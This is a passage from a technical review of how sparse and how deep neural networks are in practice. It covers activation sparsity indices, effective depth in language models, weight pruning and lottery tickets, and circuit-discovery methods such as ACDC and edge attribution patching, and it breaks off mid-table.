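Part of this rise may come from the network's shape. ResNet-50's blocks widen from 256 channels to 2,048, while the number of image positions per channel falls from 3,136 to 49. The index uses each channel's total over all positions. If every position in every channel had a 1% chance of contributing 1 and otherwise contributed nothing, all channel totals in the first blocks would be close to 31, and the Hoyer index would be about 0.02. In the last blocks, about 61% of channels would contribute nothing, and the index would be about 0.43. An untrained ResNet-50 would show how much of the measured rise comes from the network's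 shape, but the published profile does not include this baseline. The finding that contributions are sparser than activities is safer, because it comes from comparing the two within the same layer.

The same problem affects another of their results. Deleting the channels most associated with a class became much more effective between blocks 6 and 7, and they suggest that the network may represent meaning differently from block 7 on. ResNet-50 also doubles the number of channels and cuts the number of spatial positions to a quarter at that point.

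A vision transformer is a better test of layer position because all its blocks have the same shape. Melander and colleagues separately profiled the MLP neurons, the attention outputs and the state at the end of each block in ViT-B, which has 12 blocks. Contributions were again more consistently sparse than activities, but sparsity did not rise steadily. They call the trend an "inverted U", yet they describe sparsity as falling at first and rising towards the end, which is an upright U. The axis doesn't explain the mismatch, because it shows the Hoyer index, where higher values mean greater sparsity. A fall followed by a rise is the more likely reading, since the description is more specific than the label. In the MLPs, sparsity came close to its maximum near the end and then dropped in the last block.

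The last MLPs made sparse contributions, but this did not make their neurons important for particular classes. Deleting the neurons most associated with a class hurt performance on that class barely more than on others. Removing a whole MLP or attention layer from one block reduced performance by only about 10%, because the rest of the signal bypassed it.

For attention heads, the researchers did use a null model. They summed the contributions within each of the 12 heads, calculated the Hoyer index across the heads, and compared it with the index for random groups of the same dimensions. The real heads were slightly sparser, but the difference was well within the variation between images. The few important dimensions were spread across many heads.

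### Weights that serve a single rule

A layer can also become more specialised without using fewer units, if each unit serves fewer tasks. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, measured this in networks with three hidden layers of 300 ReLU neurons. Each network received two seven-bit numbers, *a* and *b*, and learned five rules at once, for computing the last seven bits of *a* + *b*, *ab*, *a*², *b*² and *a*(*a* + *b*). Each rule had its own seven output neurons, and there were 30 runs per condition.

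They scored every weight by how much removing it would change each rule's output. For each rule, they kept the top quarter of scores in each layer and set the rest to zero. They then calculated each rule's share *p* of a weight's importance. The sum of the squared shares is 1 if a weight serves one rule and 0.2 if it serves all five equally. They rescaled this sum to (Σ*p*² − 0.2)/0.8, which runs from 0 to 1. A weight that serves two rules equally scores 0.375. The layer's index is the average score over its weights, with more important weights counting more.

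Without a sparsity penalty, the median index was 0.278 in the first layer of weights, 0.375 in the second and 0.277 in the third, so the deepest layer was no more specialised than the first.

The pattern changed when Shi, Ouyang and Qian added an L1 (lasso) penalty, which penalises the absolute size of the weights. It pulls every weight towards zero with the same force, whatever its size, so it removes many weights completely. Ordinary weight decay pulls less as a weight shrinks and usually leaves a small remainder. At the lowest penalty strength, 1, the medians reached 0.440 in the second layer and 0.481 in the third. At a strength of 5, the third layer's median rose from 0.516 after 1,000 training rounds to 0.883 after 5,000. At a strength of 10, it was 0.874. The first layer remained much less specialised, and a penalty on squared weights produced less specialisation in the deeper layers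 than L1 did.

These results show an effect of the penalty, since the third layer stood out only when the penalty was present. They can't show an effect of total depth, because every network had three hidden layers. The separate outputs also help explain why the third layer changed most. If the penalty leaves a neuron connected to only one rule's output, every weight into that neuron can serve only that rule. Weights in the first layer still reach many neurons. Shi, Ouyang and Qian suggest a related reason, that early layers compute features useful for several rules, which later layers can then separate.

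The index also has a high chance level. If a random quarter of the weights were selected for each rule, all equally important, the index would be about 0.51. The networks without a penalty were below this, so their important weights tended to be important for several rules. If a random 1% of the weights were selected for each rule, the index would be about 0.98, because the selections would rarely overlap. A strong penalty shrinks the selections because many weights no longer have a measurable effect. In the sparsest case, only about 1.1% of the network's weights remained for *a*(*a* + *b*), so some of the rise to 0.883 could come from smaller selections.

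A retention test gives more direct evidence. Keeping only the weights selected for one rule preserved much of the accuracy on that rule and reduced accuracy on the other rules.

Shi, Ouyang and Qian also tested whether these small subnetworks could be combined, without retraining, to compute the rule *a*(*a* + *b*). In one version, the addition subnetwork computed *a* + *b*, the researchers rounded its outputs to bits, and the multiplication subnetwork multiplied the result by *a*. In the other, separate subnetworks computed *a*² and *ab*, and the addition subnetwork added them. At penalty strengths of 5 and 10, both versions matched or exceeded the full network's accuracy on the rule.

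The subnetworks' operations therefore worked on new inputs. But the researchers connected them from outside, passing each result back through the input layer, so the test doesn't show that the original network computed *a*(*a* + *b*) in this way. The test also worked without a penalty, although the subnetworks were much larger. A useful control would be to feed the full network's own addition output back into its inputs. If that worked as well, the result would depend on what the network had learned and not on its sparsity.

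### Do late layers build on earlier ones?

In a transformer, residual connections carry a signal called the residual stream from layer to layer, and each layer adds its output to it. Language models work surprisingly well without one of their layers, as did the residual image classifier in the last section. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) summarises earlier work in which models still worked when layers other than the first and last were skipped or swapped. In one case, researchers removed half of a model's layers with little drop in its score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Mathematics was the main exception, which makes sense if it requires more steps that depend on one another.

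Csordás and colleagues therefore focused on mathematics, mostly using ten school problems and the 80-layer language model Llama 3.1 70B. They first measured the ratio of each layer's output size to the size of the residual stream. This ratio is expected to decline somewhat with depth. If every layer added a vector of equal length in an unrelated direction, the stream would grow with the square root of the number of layers, and the ratio would fall smoothly from 16% at layer 40 to 11% at layer 80. The measured ratio instead stayed fairly constant in the first half of the network and dropped sharply near the middle. At about the same point, layers changed from mostly erasing what was in the stream to mostly strengthening it.

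They then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the output of each later layer changed. For example, if a later layer normally adds (3, 4) to the stream and adds (3, 3) after the skip, the change has length 1 and the original has length 5, so the relative change is 20%. Skipping a layer in the first half changed the outputs of later layers a lot. Skipping one in the second half changed them little, but affected the model's prediction about as much as skipping one in the first half. The late layers were therefore important, but worked largely independently of one another.

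In another version, they skipped the layer only at earlier positions in the text and measured the effect on later positions. Layers in the second half had almost no effect, apart from a few at the very top. Some decline with depth is again expected, because layer 70 can affect later positions only through attention in layers 71 to 80, while layer 10 can do so through 70 layers. But that would produce a gradual decline rather than a sharp drop in the middle.

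The paper concludes that the second half of the layers mainly refines the next-token prediction. Evidence for this comes from the logit lens, which applies the model's output weights to the residual stream after each layer. The intermediate predictions began to approach the final one at about the layer where the other measures changed.

They also trained linear maps to predict the internal states of the 48-layer Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the 28-layer Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar work over more layers. Even the best match can miss much of the larger model's state, so this doesn't rule out new computation there.

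### Effective depth and harder problems

The number of layers that do substantial work is often called a model's effective depth, but there is no standard way to measure it. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) uses three definitions. The first is the layer where outputs change from erasing the residual stream to strengthening it. The other two use the logit lens to compare each layer's prediction with the final one. One takes the layer where the difference between the predictions falls below half its maximum, and the other takes the layer where the overlap between their top five tokens exceeds 0.3. The table gives the results as a share of all layers, for instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models on school maths problems.

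| Model | Layers | Erasing to strengthening | Half the maximum difference | Top-five overlap above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 75% | 82% | 86% |
| 7B | 28 | 75% | 93% | 96% |
| 14B | 48 | 69% | 88% | 96% |
| 32B | 64 | 73% | 92% | 95% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the share of unused depth is roughly constant across model sizes, so larger models also have more layers that add little. But the amount depends on the measure. In the 32B model, it is 27% by the first measure and 5% by the last. The measures can also be unstable across tasks. For one small reasoning model, the second measure gave layer 20 on an easy language task, layer 1 on school maths and layer 24 on competition maths.

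If a model composes intermediate results, harder problems should need more layers. Hu and colleagues found no consistent increase in the number of layers used from everyday language to school maths to competition maths. Models trained to write out long reasoning didn't use more of their layers either, which suggests that they improve by producing more text rather than by computing more in each forward pass.

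Csordás and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance. In an 80-layer model, the score is 40.5 if importance is spread evenly over all the layers and 20.5 if it is spread evenly over the first 40. They tested 20 examples at each difficulty level of a maths dataset and 20 at each number of steps in a set of factual questions. The score didn't rise with difficulty or the number of steps.

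This test's score counts only effects on later positions in the text, so it would miss a final step that late layers carried out at the position where the model gives its answer. Late layers influence one another only weakly, which makes a long chain of such steps unlikely but isn't evidence against a single one.

A reply, *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), controlled difficulty more precisely by varying the length of a chain of relations. It reports some evidence that models use more layers to combine information across tokens when the chain is longer. The evidence was strongest for models trained with fewer constraints, which also reached plausible predictions earlier on easier tasks. Csordás and colleagues had seen something similar in small models trained from scratch on mathematics, where later steps used more layers. Fixed use of depth may therefore result from how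 large language models are trained, rather than from a limit of transformers in general.

The number of layers a model needs also varies within an answer. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung et al., 2025) found that the first token of a multi-token factual answer needed more layers than the tokens after it. The paper describes the early layers' predictions as guesses of common words, which later layers replace with words that fit the context.

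*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) chooses a schedule of layers for each input without retraining the model. Harder inputs needed longer schedules. This is evidence that extra passes through existing layers can help, but it doesn't show how a model uses its layers when each runs only once.

### The order of steps in multi-step questions

Questions with known intermediate answers allow a more direct test of composition. If a model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas by first identifying the state, "Texas" should appear in an earlier layer than "Austin". *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, describes several studies in which early layers find the intermediate entity and later layers use it.

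*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports the opposite order for longer questions. It uses Patchscopes, a method that copies an internal state into a separate prompt and has the model express that state's content in words. For questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, the table shows the average earliest layer at which Patchscopes recovered each entity from the question's last token. The last number in each row is for the final answer.

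| Steps in the question | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | After step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.8 | 10.1 | | |
| 3 | 17.8 | 15.3 | 4.6 | |
| 4 | 19.4 | 13.2 | 6.1 | 4.2 |

On four-step questions, the final answer could be decoded about 15 layers before the first intermediate entity. This doesn't fit a circuit that completes one step per group of layers. The older model GPT-J showed a weaker form of this pattern on four-step questions but had the expected order on two-step ones. The models may have learned direct associations between the question and the answer. The early answers could also be an artifact of Patchscopes, because the model continues to compute after it receives the copied state and might finish the reasoning then.

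The expected order occurs in some trained networks. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) examined a model trained with a recurrent architecture, which reuses layers. The second step began at layer 6 and used the intermediate entity and relation represented at layer 5. The evidence is that, under the logit lens, the final entity's probability began to rise at layer 6 as the second relation's probability began to fall.

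Tasks can also differ in where their computation starts. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) replaced the internal states of an instruction's keywords, one layer at a time, in three Llama models. The replacement often changed the answer up to a certain layer, but rarely did in later layers. That layer varied between tasks and models, so an average over many tasks can hide differences in how a model uses its depth.

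### Why a model can lose a layer

Deleting a late layer may barely change the answer for at least three reasons. Another layer may already provide the same information (redundancy), the deleted layer may make only small refinements, or later layers may make up for the loss, as attention heads often do (self-repair).

Two further tests help separate these. One deletes the layer but freezes the outputs of all later layers at their original values, so they can't react. The other deletes the layer together with its suspected substitute. In the invented example below, the numbers are the drops in the correct answer's score.

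| Role of the layer | Delete it | Delete it, later layers frozen | Delete it and the suspected substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another layer duplicates it | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| It makes small refinements | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Later layers repair its loss | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Later layers build on it | 6 | 1 | 6 |

In the last row, later layers build on a result and make the damage worse when they are free to react. Freezing them therefore reduces the effect, whereas freezing layers that repair the loss increases it. A layer can do both for different inputs, so it is best to compare the two tests on each input before averaging.

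The freezing test must also include the model's normalisation steps, which rescale the residual stream to a standard size. If deleting a layer makes the stream smaller, the rescaling enlarges everything that remains, which can restore part of the score even though no other layer has changed what it does.

The results for Llama 3.1 70B fit refinement best. Skipping a late layer changed the prediction but had little effect on later layers, which is evidence against both complete redundancy and large-scale repair. A small change in a layer's total output could still matter if it directly affects the score of the correct answer, so the freezing test would be worth running.

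*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that a language model's prediction error falls roughly in inverse proportion to depth. It suggests that many similar layers average out one another's errors, so the layers are partly redundant but together refine the prediction. If twenty layers each gave an independent estimate of the same quantity, the squared error of their average would be a twentieth of the error of one. Removing one layer would raise that error by only about 5%, while removing ten would double it. Deleting progressively larger groups of layers can therefore reveal an increase in error that is easy to miss when deleting one layer at a time.

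Averaging can also coexist with composition. In the same paper, predicting factual statements required two groups of layers with different functions, and the averaging could take place within each group. Swapping layers would test this, because swaps within a group should do little harm, much less than swaps between the groups.

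## Measuring sparsity by pruning weights

Skipping a layer removes all of its weights at once, but a layer that the network needs may still contain many unnecessary weights. Pruning removes individual weights to measure how few the network needs.

### How to run a pruning test

1. Score every weight by its estimated importance.
2. Remove the lowest-scoring weights, using either one ranking for the whole network (global pruning) or a separate ranking for each layer.
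3. Train the remaining weights again, or leave them as they are.
4. Measure the loss on examples outside the training set, and repeat at several sizes. The result is the smallest network whose loss stays within a tolerance chosen in advance.

The fraction of weights that remain after pruning is called the density. A pruning test gives only an upper limit on the density a network needs, because pruning with a better score might leave a smaller network that works just as well.

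The measured sparsity depends heavily on how much accuracy loss is tolerated. *On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) removed the smallest weights from 25 ordinarily trained ResNet-18 image classifiers and did not retrain them. A median accuracy of 46% required keeping 70% of the weights, while an accuracy of 45% required keeping only 60% of them.

The most common way to choose which weights to prune is by magnitude, removing the smallest first. After training, the loss is close to a minimum, so removing a weight *w* raises it by about *hw*²/2, where *h* is the curvature of the loss along that weight. Removing a weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 100 raises the loss by 0.5, while removing a weight of 1 with a curvature of 0.2 raises it by only 0.1. Magnitude pruning would remove the smaller weight first, even though this raises the loss more. *How Sparse Can We Prune A Deep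 Network* (2023) calculated that when the curvature stays the same, a network with larger weights can be pruned less.

Many gradient-based scores multiply each weight by the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. Near a minimum these slopes are close to zero, so the scores can be poor predictors of the effect of removing a weight entirely.

Learned masking gives each weight an on-off switch and trains the switches to keep the loss low. *GroupMask* (2026) does this for groups of weights in large language models and leaves the weights themselves unchanged. Learned masks can find smaller networks than fixed scores, but training the switches may put together a solution that the original network never used.

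Han and colleagues found in 2015 that pruning in several rounds works better than pruning all at once, according to the survey *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020). If two weights have the same function, each may look unimportant until the other is removed. When weights are scored by magnitude, the rounds help only if the network trains between them, because pruning alone doesn't change the magnitudes of the remaining weights.

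Ranking weights separately within each layer can leave small layers with too few weights. In one version of the image classifier VGG-19, the first layer has 1,728 weights and the last convolutional layer has 2.35 million. If pruning keeps 1.5% of the weights in every layer, the first keeps 26 and the last about 35,000. Ranking all the network's weights together can keep more of the first layer, but it can also remove every weight in a layer.

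### What retraining changes

Suppose ten identical neurons in a trained network detect the same pattern, and each supplies a tenth of the signal to the next layer. Removing nine of them cuts the signal to a tenth, so the network may fail. Retraining can restore the signal by increasing the remaining neuron's outgoing weights tenfold.

Pruning without retraining measures how much of the trained network is in use, which in this example is all ten neurons. If the network is retrained after pruning, one neuron is enough, but this shows what a smaller network could learn. Only the result without retraining is evidence about how concentrated the computation is in the original network. Even that result can overstate how many weights the computation needs, because removing many small weights may disrupt the scale of a layer's activations without destroying any information.

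### Lottery tickets

The best-known pruning experiments use retraining. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed that a large network with random starting weights already contains a small subnetwork that could learn the task on its own. They called this subnetwork a winning ticket.

To find a small trainable network inside a larger one, "The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" trained the full network, removed its smallest weights and reset the rest to their starting values. It then trained this smaller network and repeated the process, removing about 20% of the remaining weights each time. The main example was LeNet, a digit classifier with 266,000 weights in three layers. After about 15 rounds, only 3.6% of the weights were left, and the network still trained to the accuracy of the full one.

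The weights' starting values mattered as well as the connections. When Frankle and Carbin kept the connections but drew new random weights, accuracy fell below the full network's once only 21.1% of the weights remained, compared with 2.9% when they kept the original starting weights. They conjectured, but did not test, that SGD finds and trains a well-initialised subset of the weights.

Larger networks needed changes to the method. For VGG-19 and a 20-layer residual network, Frankle and Carbin had to lower the learning rate or raise it gradually at the start of training. In *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) instead rewound the remaining weights to their values from slightly later in training. A ResNet-50 with 70% of its weights removed lost no accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, when it was retrained from the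 values its weights had 4.4% of the way through training.

The follow-up paper, *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019), shows how poorly larger networks perform when their remaining weights are reset to their initial values after pruning. The table gives test accuracies, and the pruned networks in each row have the same density.

| Network | Full network | Pruned, original starting weights | Pruned, new random weights | Randomly chosen connections |
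|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 98.3% | 98.2% | 97.5% | 96.7% |
| ResNet-20 | 91.7% | 88.5% | 88.8% | 88.6% |
| VGG-16 | 93.7% | 90.9% | 91.0% | 89.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 73.7% | 73.4% | 73.1% |
| Inception-v3 | 78.1% | 75.7% | 75.5% | 75.2% |

To explain the failures, they trained two copies of a network on the same data in different orders and tested mixtures of the two sets of final weights. They called the network stable if the mixtures had almost the same error as the copies. LeNet was stable from the start, ResNet-20 after 3% of training and ResNet-50 after 20%. Pruned networks reached full accuracy only when they were stable.

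Maene, Li and Moens (2021), in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, found that large networks can be reset fully to their starting weights if the training method is more stable. But their experiments also supported the view that winning tickets simply retrain to the same regions of weight space as the original solution. They conclude that iterative magnitude pruning couldn't have found the tickets without first training the full network.

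The starting weights also play a simpler role than first thought. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) could replace the starting values of all the remaining weights in a layer with a single constant, as long as each kept its original sign. *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) describes a variant that restarts only the learning-rate schedule, without rewinding the weights.

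Lottery tickets show that a sparse network can learn the task with help from a larger one, but not that the larger network relies mainly on those same weights, so they are weaker evidence for sparse circuits than they seem. A simple check is to apply the ticket's mask to the larger network's fully trained weights and measure the accuracy before any retraining.

### From weights to paths

In a network without residual connections, a path survives pruning only if all of its weights do. If pruning keeps a random fraction *p* of the weights in each of *L* layers, the expected fraction of surviving paths is *p*^*L*. The last column of the table assumes 100 neurons at every level, including the inputs and outputs.

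| Layers of weights (*L*) | Paths left at 50% density | Paths left at 10% density | Number left at 10% density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 1% | 10⁴ of 10⁶ |
| 4 | 6.25% | 0.01% | 10⁶ of 10¹⁰ |
| 8 | 0.39% | 0.000001% | 10¹⁰ of 10¹⁸ |

If each layer has the same density, adding a layer cuts the share of paths that survive pruning to a tenth but multiplies the number of surviving paths by ten. A researcher could use the same pruning result to claim that deeper networks are much sparser or much denser in paths, so both figures should appear next to the density of each layer.

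If the layers have different densities, the fraction of paths kept is the product of those densities. Four layers of equal size at 10% density each keep 0.01% of the paths. Densities of 1%, 1%, 19% and 19% have the same average but keep only 0.00036%.

The number of surviving paths also depends on which weights survive. In the four-layer network with 100 neurons per level, pruning could leave only the weights into ten neurons in the first layer and only the weights out of those ten in the second. Repeating this in the third and fourth layers leaves 10% of each layer's weights but 1% of the paths, a hundred times the share expected from random pruning. If the only weights left in the second layer came from neurons that no longer receive any input, no path would survive. Setting every surviving weight to 1 and calculating the path sum behind SynFlow gives the exact number of surviving paths.

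### Layer collapse

If pruning removes every weight in one layer, it cuts every path from input to output, however many weights remain in other layers. Tanaka and colleagues call this layer collapse if the method could have removed weights from other layers instead. In a residual network, removing all of a layer's weights cuts only the paths that pass through the module containing that layer.

In theory, pruning can leave as few as one weight per layer, which would make LeNet about 89,000 times smaller. If LeNet's three remaining weights line up, they form a single path. Most methods empty a whole layer long before reaching this limit. In untrained VGG-19 networks, random pruning first emptied the layer with the fewest weights. Magnitude pruning emptied the widest layers, because the usual starting weights are smaller there. Two gradient-based methods removed the most from the layer with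 the most weights.

As with SynFlow's scores, each layer's total is roughly the same, so weights in larger layers get lower scores on average. LeNet's layers have 235,200, 30,000 and 1,000 weights. Suppose each layer's total score is 1, shared equally among its weights. Keeping the highest-scoring 10% of the network's weights in one step would then keep the whole last layer, most of the middle one and none of the first. Pruning in small rounds and recomputing the scores each time raises the first layer's average score as the layer shrinks. At the same overall density, the first two layers would then keep about 13,000 weights each.

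Magnitude scores show a similar pattern after training. In a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, Tanaka and colleagues found that the average squared weight in a layer was roughly inversely proportional to the layer's size. Global magnitude pruning therefore removes a larger share of the weights in bigger layers, even if those layers are no less important. The share of weights that survives in each layer is evidence of learned structure only if it differs from what layer sizes alone would produce.

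### Which layers tolerate pruning in language models

In Han and colleagues' experiments, the layers nearest the input were the most sensitive to pruning. It is less clear which layers are most sensitive in large language models. Researchers usually prune these models without retraining them, because retraining takes a lot of compute, and recent work focuses on how much to remove from each layer.

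*PALS* (2026) prunes a smaller share of the weights in layers with very large activations. In Llama 2 7B, this gave a perplexity of 11, compared with 24 when each layer's share was random and 47 when it was based on gradients. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and lower is better. According to the paper, gradients did poorly because they describe the effect of tiny changes to the weights, while pruning makes large ones. This is a reason to be cautious about layer profiles, since a plausible measure of importance did worse than random shares.

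Other results suggest that how pruning is divided among layers often matters little. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) removed 20% of the weights from two reasoning models. Pruning layers equally or unequally gave similar results in Qwen3-8B, though results varied more in s1.1-7B. With so little pruning, most layers may have had enough weights left either way. *Curvature-Weighted Capacity Allocation* (2026) removed half of the weights from Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B and found mixed benefits from unequal pruning. But it capped pruning at 51% per layer in Mistral and 55% in Gemma, so the amount pruned could hardly differ between layers. *PALS* keeps every layer within five percentage points of the target. These studies therefore can't show how much layers differ in the share of weights they need.

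*GroupMask* found that learning a separate density for each layer worked better than using the same density for every layer. The paper contrasts this with earlier results for a stricter format that keeps a fixed number of weights in every small block.

How much pruning a layer tolerates also depends on the rest of the network. *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity* (2026) added disturbances of different sizes to individual transformer layers and measured how the other layers responded. The responses varied widely between layers, and the other layers absorbed a disturbance only when it was about as large as those that pruning causes. A layer may therefore look sparse because other layers compensate for what it loses, similar to the self-repair described in the last section.

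### Do deeper networks tolerate more pruning?

Frankle and Carbin's small image classifiers allow a comparison between networks of different depths but nearly equal size. Conv-4 has four convolutional layers and 2.4 million weights. Conv-6 has six convolutional layers and, going by its layer sizes, 2.3 million weights, although Frankle and Carbin list 1.7 million. With retraining, both stayed above their original accuracy until only about 2% of their weights were left, so the extra depth made no clear difference. The comparison is only rough, because about half of Conv-6's weights are in convolutional layers, compared with about a tenth of Conv-4's, and convolutional and fully connected layers were pruned at different rates.

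Rosenfeld, Frankle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Predictability of Pruning Across Scales*, pruned residual networks with 8 to 98 layers and many widths, again with retraining. Once pruning had clearly raised the error, networks with the same value of *l*^φ × *w*^ψ × *d* had about the same error, where *l* is total depth, *w* is width, *d* is density, and φ and ψ are fitted constants. A deeper network of the same width can therefore reach a given error at a lower density, but it also starts with more weights.

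A fair comparison of depths keeps the starting number of weights fixed. In these networks that number is proportional to *l* × *w*², so a network four times as deep must be half as wide. This multiplies the quantity by 4^φ/2^ψ, so depth helps only if φ is greater than ψ/2. If ψ were 1, for example, the deeper network would need half the density if φ were 1, the same density if φ were 0.5, and 41% higher density if φ were 0.25. Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted both constants but do not report their values, so their published results don't show whether depth helps.

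The answer can also depend on how the error tolerance is defined. The calculation above compares networks at the same error. If each network may instead exceed its own unpruned error by at most, say, 5%, one with a lower unpruned error has a stricter target and needs a higher density. Rosenfeld and colleagues also found that the smallest network for a given error comes from pruning a somewhat larger one until its error has started to rise. Pruning a network only as far as it still matches its unpruned error therefore doesn't produce the smallest network with that error.

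Deeper networks may tolerate less pruning if they are not retrained afterwards. *Deep neural networks with dependent weights* (2022) analyses very wide networks with random weights and finds that pruning errors accumulate from layer to layer, so they are larger in deeper networks. Trained networks may behave differently. A direct test would be to train networks of several depths, adjusting their widths so that they all have the same number of weights, and then prune each one with and without retraining.

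### Masks that work on untrained networks

Pruning can also raise a network's accuracy well above chance while its remaining weights are still random. Zhou and colleagues trained a network and identified the weights that became large without changing sign. They then reset those weights to their original random values and pruned the rest. The pruned network reached 80% accuracy on handwritten digits and 24% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% for guessing on either dataset. Replacing each remaining weight with a constant of the same sign raised these figures to 86% and 41%.

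They then froze the weights and trained only the masks. The best masks reached 98.0% accuracy on the digits, compared with 97.7% for a network with trained weights. On CIFAR-10, the best masks reached 76.5%, compared with 78.3% for a network with trained weights.

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, scaled this up to ImageNet. Their method gives every weight a score, uses only the top-scoring weights in each layer and adjusts the scores by gradient descent. Keeping 30% of the weights in an untrained Wide ResNet-50 gave 73.3% accuracy, as high as a trained ResNet-34 with slightly more weights. That result used constant weights with random signs, and accuracy was about 68% with ordinary random weights. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, made every layer of a translation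 model by applying a different mask to the same random layer. With pretrained word representations, the model reached 98% of a small trained transformer's score on one dataset and 92% of a larger trained transformer's score on another.

*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020) explains why pruning alone can make a wide enough random network imitate a target network half as deep. To imitate a weight of 0.37, for example, pruning keeps two neurons from a wide random layer, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs. In each neuron, the incoming and outgoing weights multiply to about 0.37. The random network needs twice the depth because it uses two layers to imitate each layer of the target.

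A mask can therefore store a solution, just as weights can. Specifying which half of LeNet's 266,000 weights to keep takes about 266,000 bits, and specifying which 1% to keep takes about 21,500. Magnitude pruning without retraining has far less freedom, because once the weights are fixed, the only choice is how many to remove. A network that still works after this kind of pruning is better evidence of learned structure than a learned mask with the same density and accuracy.

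A learned mask needs to be compared with one found by the same search on an untrained network of the same shape. The trained network's mask is evidence of learned structure only if it is much smaller or more accurate. To test the effect of depth, this control has to be repeated at every depth, because untrained networks also give better masks as they get deeper. In Ramanujan and colleagues' experiments, keeping 30% of the weights gave 68.6% accuracy in an untrained ResNet-50 and 72.3% in an untrained ResNet-101. The deeper network's mask also kept more weights (13 million versus 7.6 million), so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

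## Measuring sparsity by finding circuits for single tasks

A network may need most of its weights to perform all its tasks, but only a few parts for one narrow behaviour, such as choosing between "he" and "she". Pruning for overall accuracy would miss this. Circuit discovery is the search for the part of a model that carries out a single behaviour, usually in a language model whose weights stay fixed.

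### The procedure

1. Define the behaviour and a score for it. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The usual score is the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John".
2. Pair each prompt with a contrasting one that has a different answer, such as the same sentence with Mary giving the apple.
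3. Choose the graph. The nodes are usually attention heads and MLPs. Each one reads the sum of all earlier outputs from the residual stream, so it has an edge from every component in every earlier layer.
4. Score the edges, or train a mask that switches them on and off.
5. Select a circuit, either of a fixed size or the smallest one that reaches a chosen score.
6. Test it on new prompts. Edges in the circuit work normally, and all other edges carry their values from the contrasting prompt.

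The usual score for a circuit is faithfulness, (circuit − baseline) / (full model − baseline), where the baseline is the score when every edge carries its contrasting value. If the logit difference is 4 for the full model, −2 for the baseline and 3 for the circuit, faithfulness is 5/6, or 83%. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the smallest circuit that reaches 85%, so this circuit would not qualify and the next step would be to test a larger one.

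The contrasting prompts also determine which parts of the model the search can leave out of the circuit. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, describe a task where the model must remember the type of a variable. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so edges outside the circuit still carry the correct name. The search can therefore omit the part that copies the name, even though the model needs it to do the task.

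### How the search methods differ

A small example shows how the main methods differ. Two edges each carry a signal of 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrasting one. The output is the sum of the two signals, capped at 1, so either edge alone is enough for the full output.

**ACDC** (automatic circuit discovery) tests edges one at a time. It replaces each edge's value with its contrasting value and removes the edge if the score changes by less than a threshold. In this example, it removes the first edge it tests because the other edge still produces an output of 1. It then keeps the other edge, so which edge remains depends on the order of testing.

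**Edge attribution patching (EAP)** estimates the effects of all edges at once by multiplying the change in each edge's signal by the output's sensitivity to that signal. On the original prompt the sum is 2, well above the cap, so the sensitivity is zero and both edges score zero. EAP-IG, which averages the sensitivity over points between the two prompts, gives each edge 0.5.

**Edge Pruning** (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024, *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*) trains a mask that gives each edge a number between 0 and 1. This number sets the blend of the edge's original and contrasting values. Gradient descent adjusts the numbers to keep the output close to the full model's, while a penalty reduces the number of edges. The method then rounds each number to 0 or 1. In the example, the smallest solution keeps either one of the two edges.

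The same two-edge computation can therefore yield a circuit of zero, one or two edges. Each one-edge circuit is enough to produce the output, but it omits the other edge, which could also produce it.

**Attribution graphs** change both the units of a circuit and the way it is found. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's MLPs with cross-layer transcoders, networks trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs from a sparse set of learned features. For a single prompt, they held the attention patterns fixed, which makes the effect of one feature on another linear and easy to calculate. The graph shows the strongest of these effects. Lindsey and colleagues used this method to find the route from Dallas to Texas to Austin. The graph doesn't show why the attention heads attended where they did, and each graph covers only one prompt. A transcoder feature can also write to many later layers,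 so a chain of several steps in the model may appear as a single edge.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared three of these methods on GPT-2 small, using IOI prompts with 30 sentence templates. Each method found its circuit from 200 examples and kept about 3.4% of the edges. KL divergence measures how much the circuit's predictions differ from the full model's, and is zero when they are identical.

| Method | KL divergence | Time |
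|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds |
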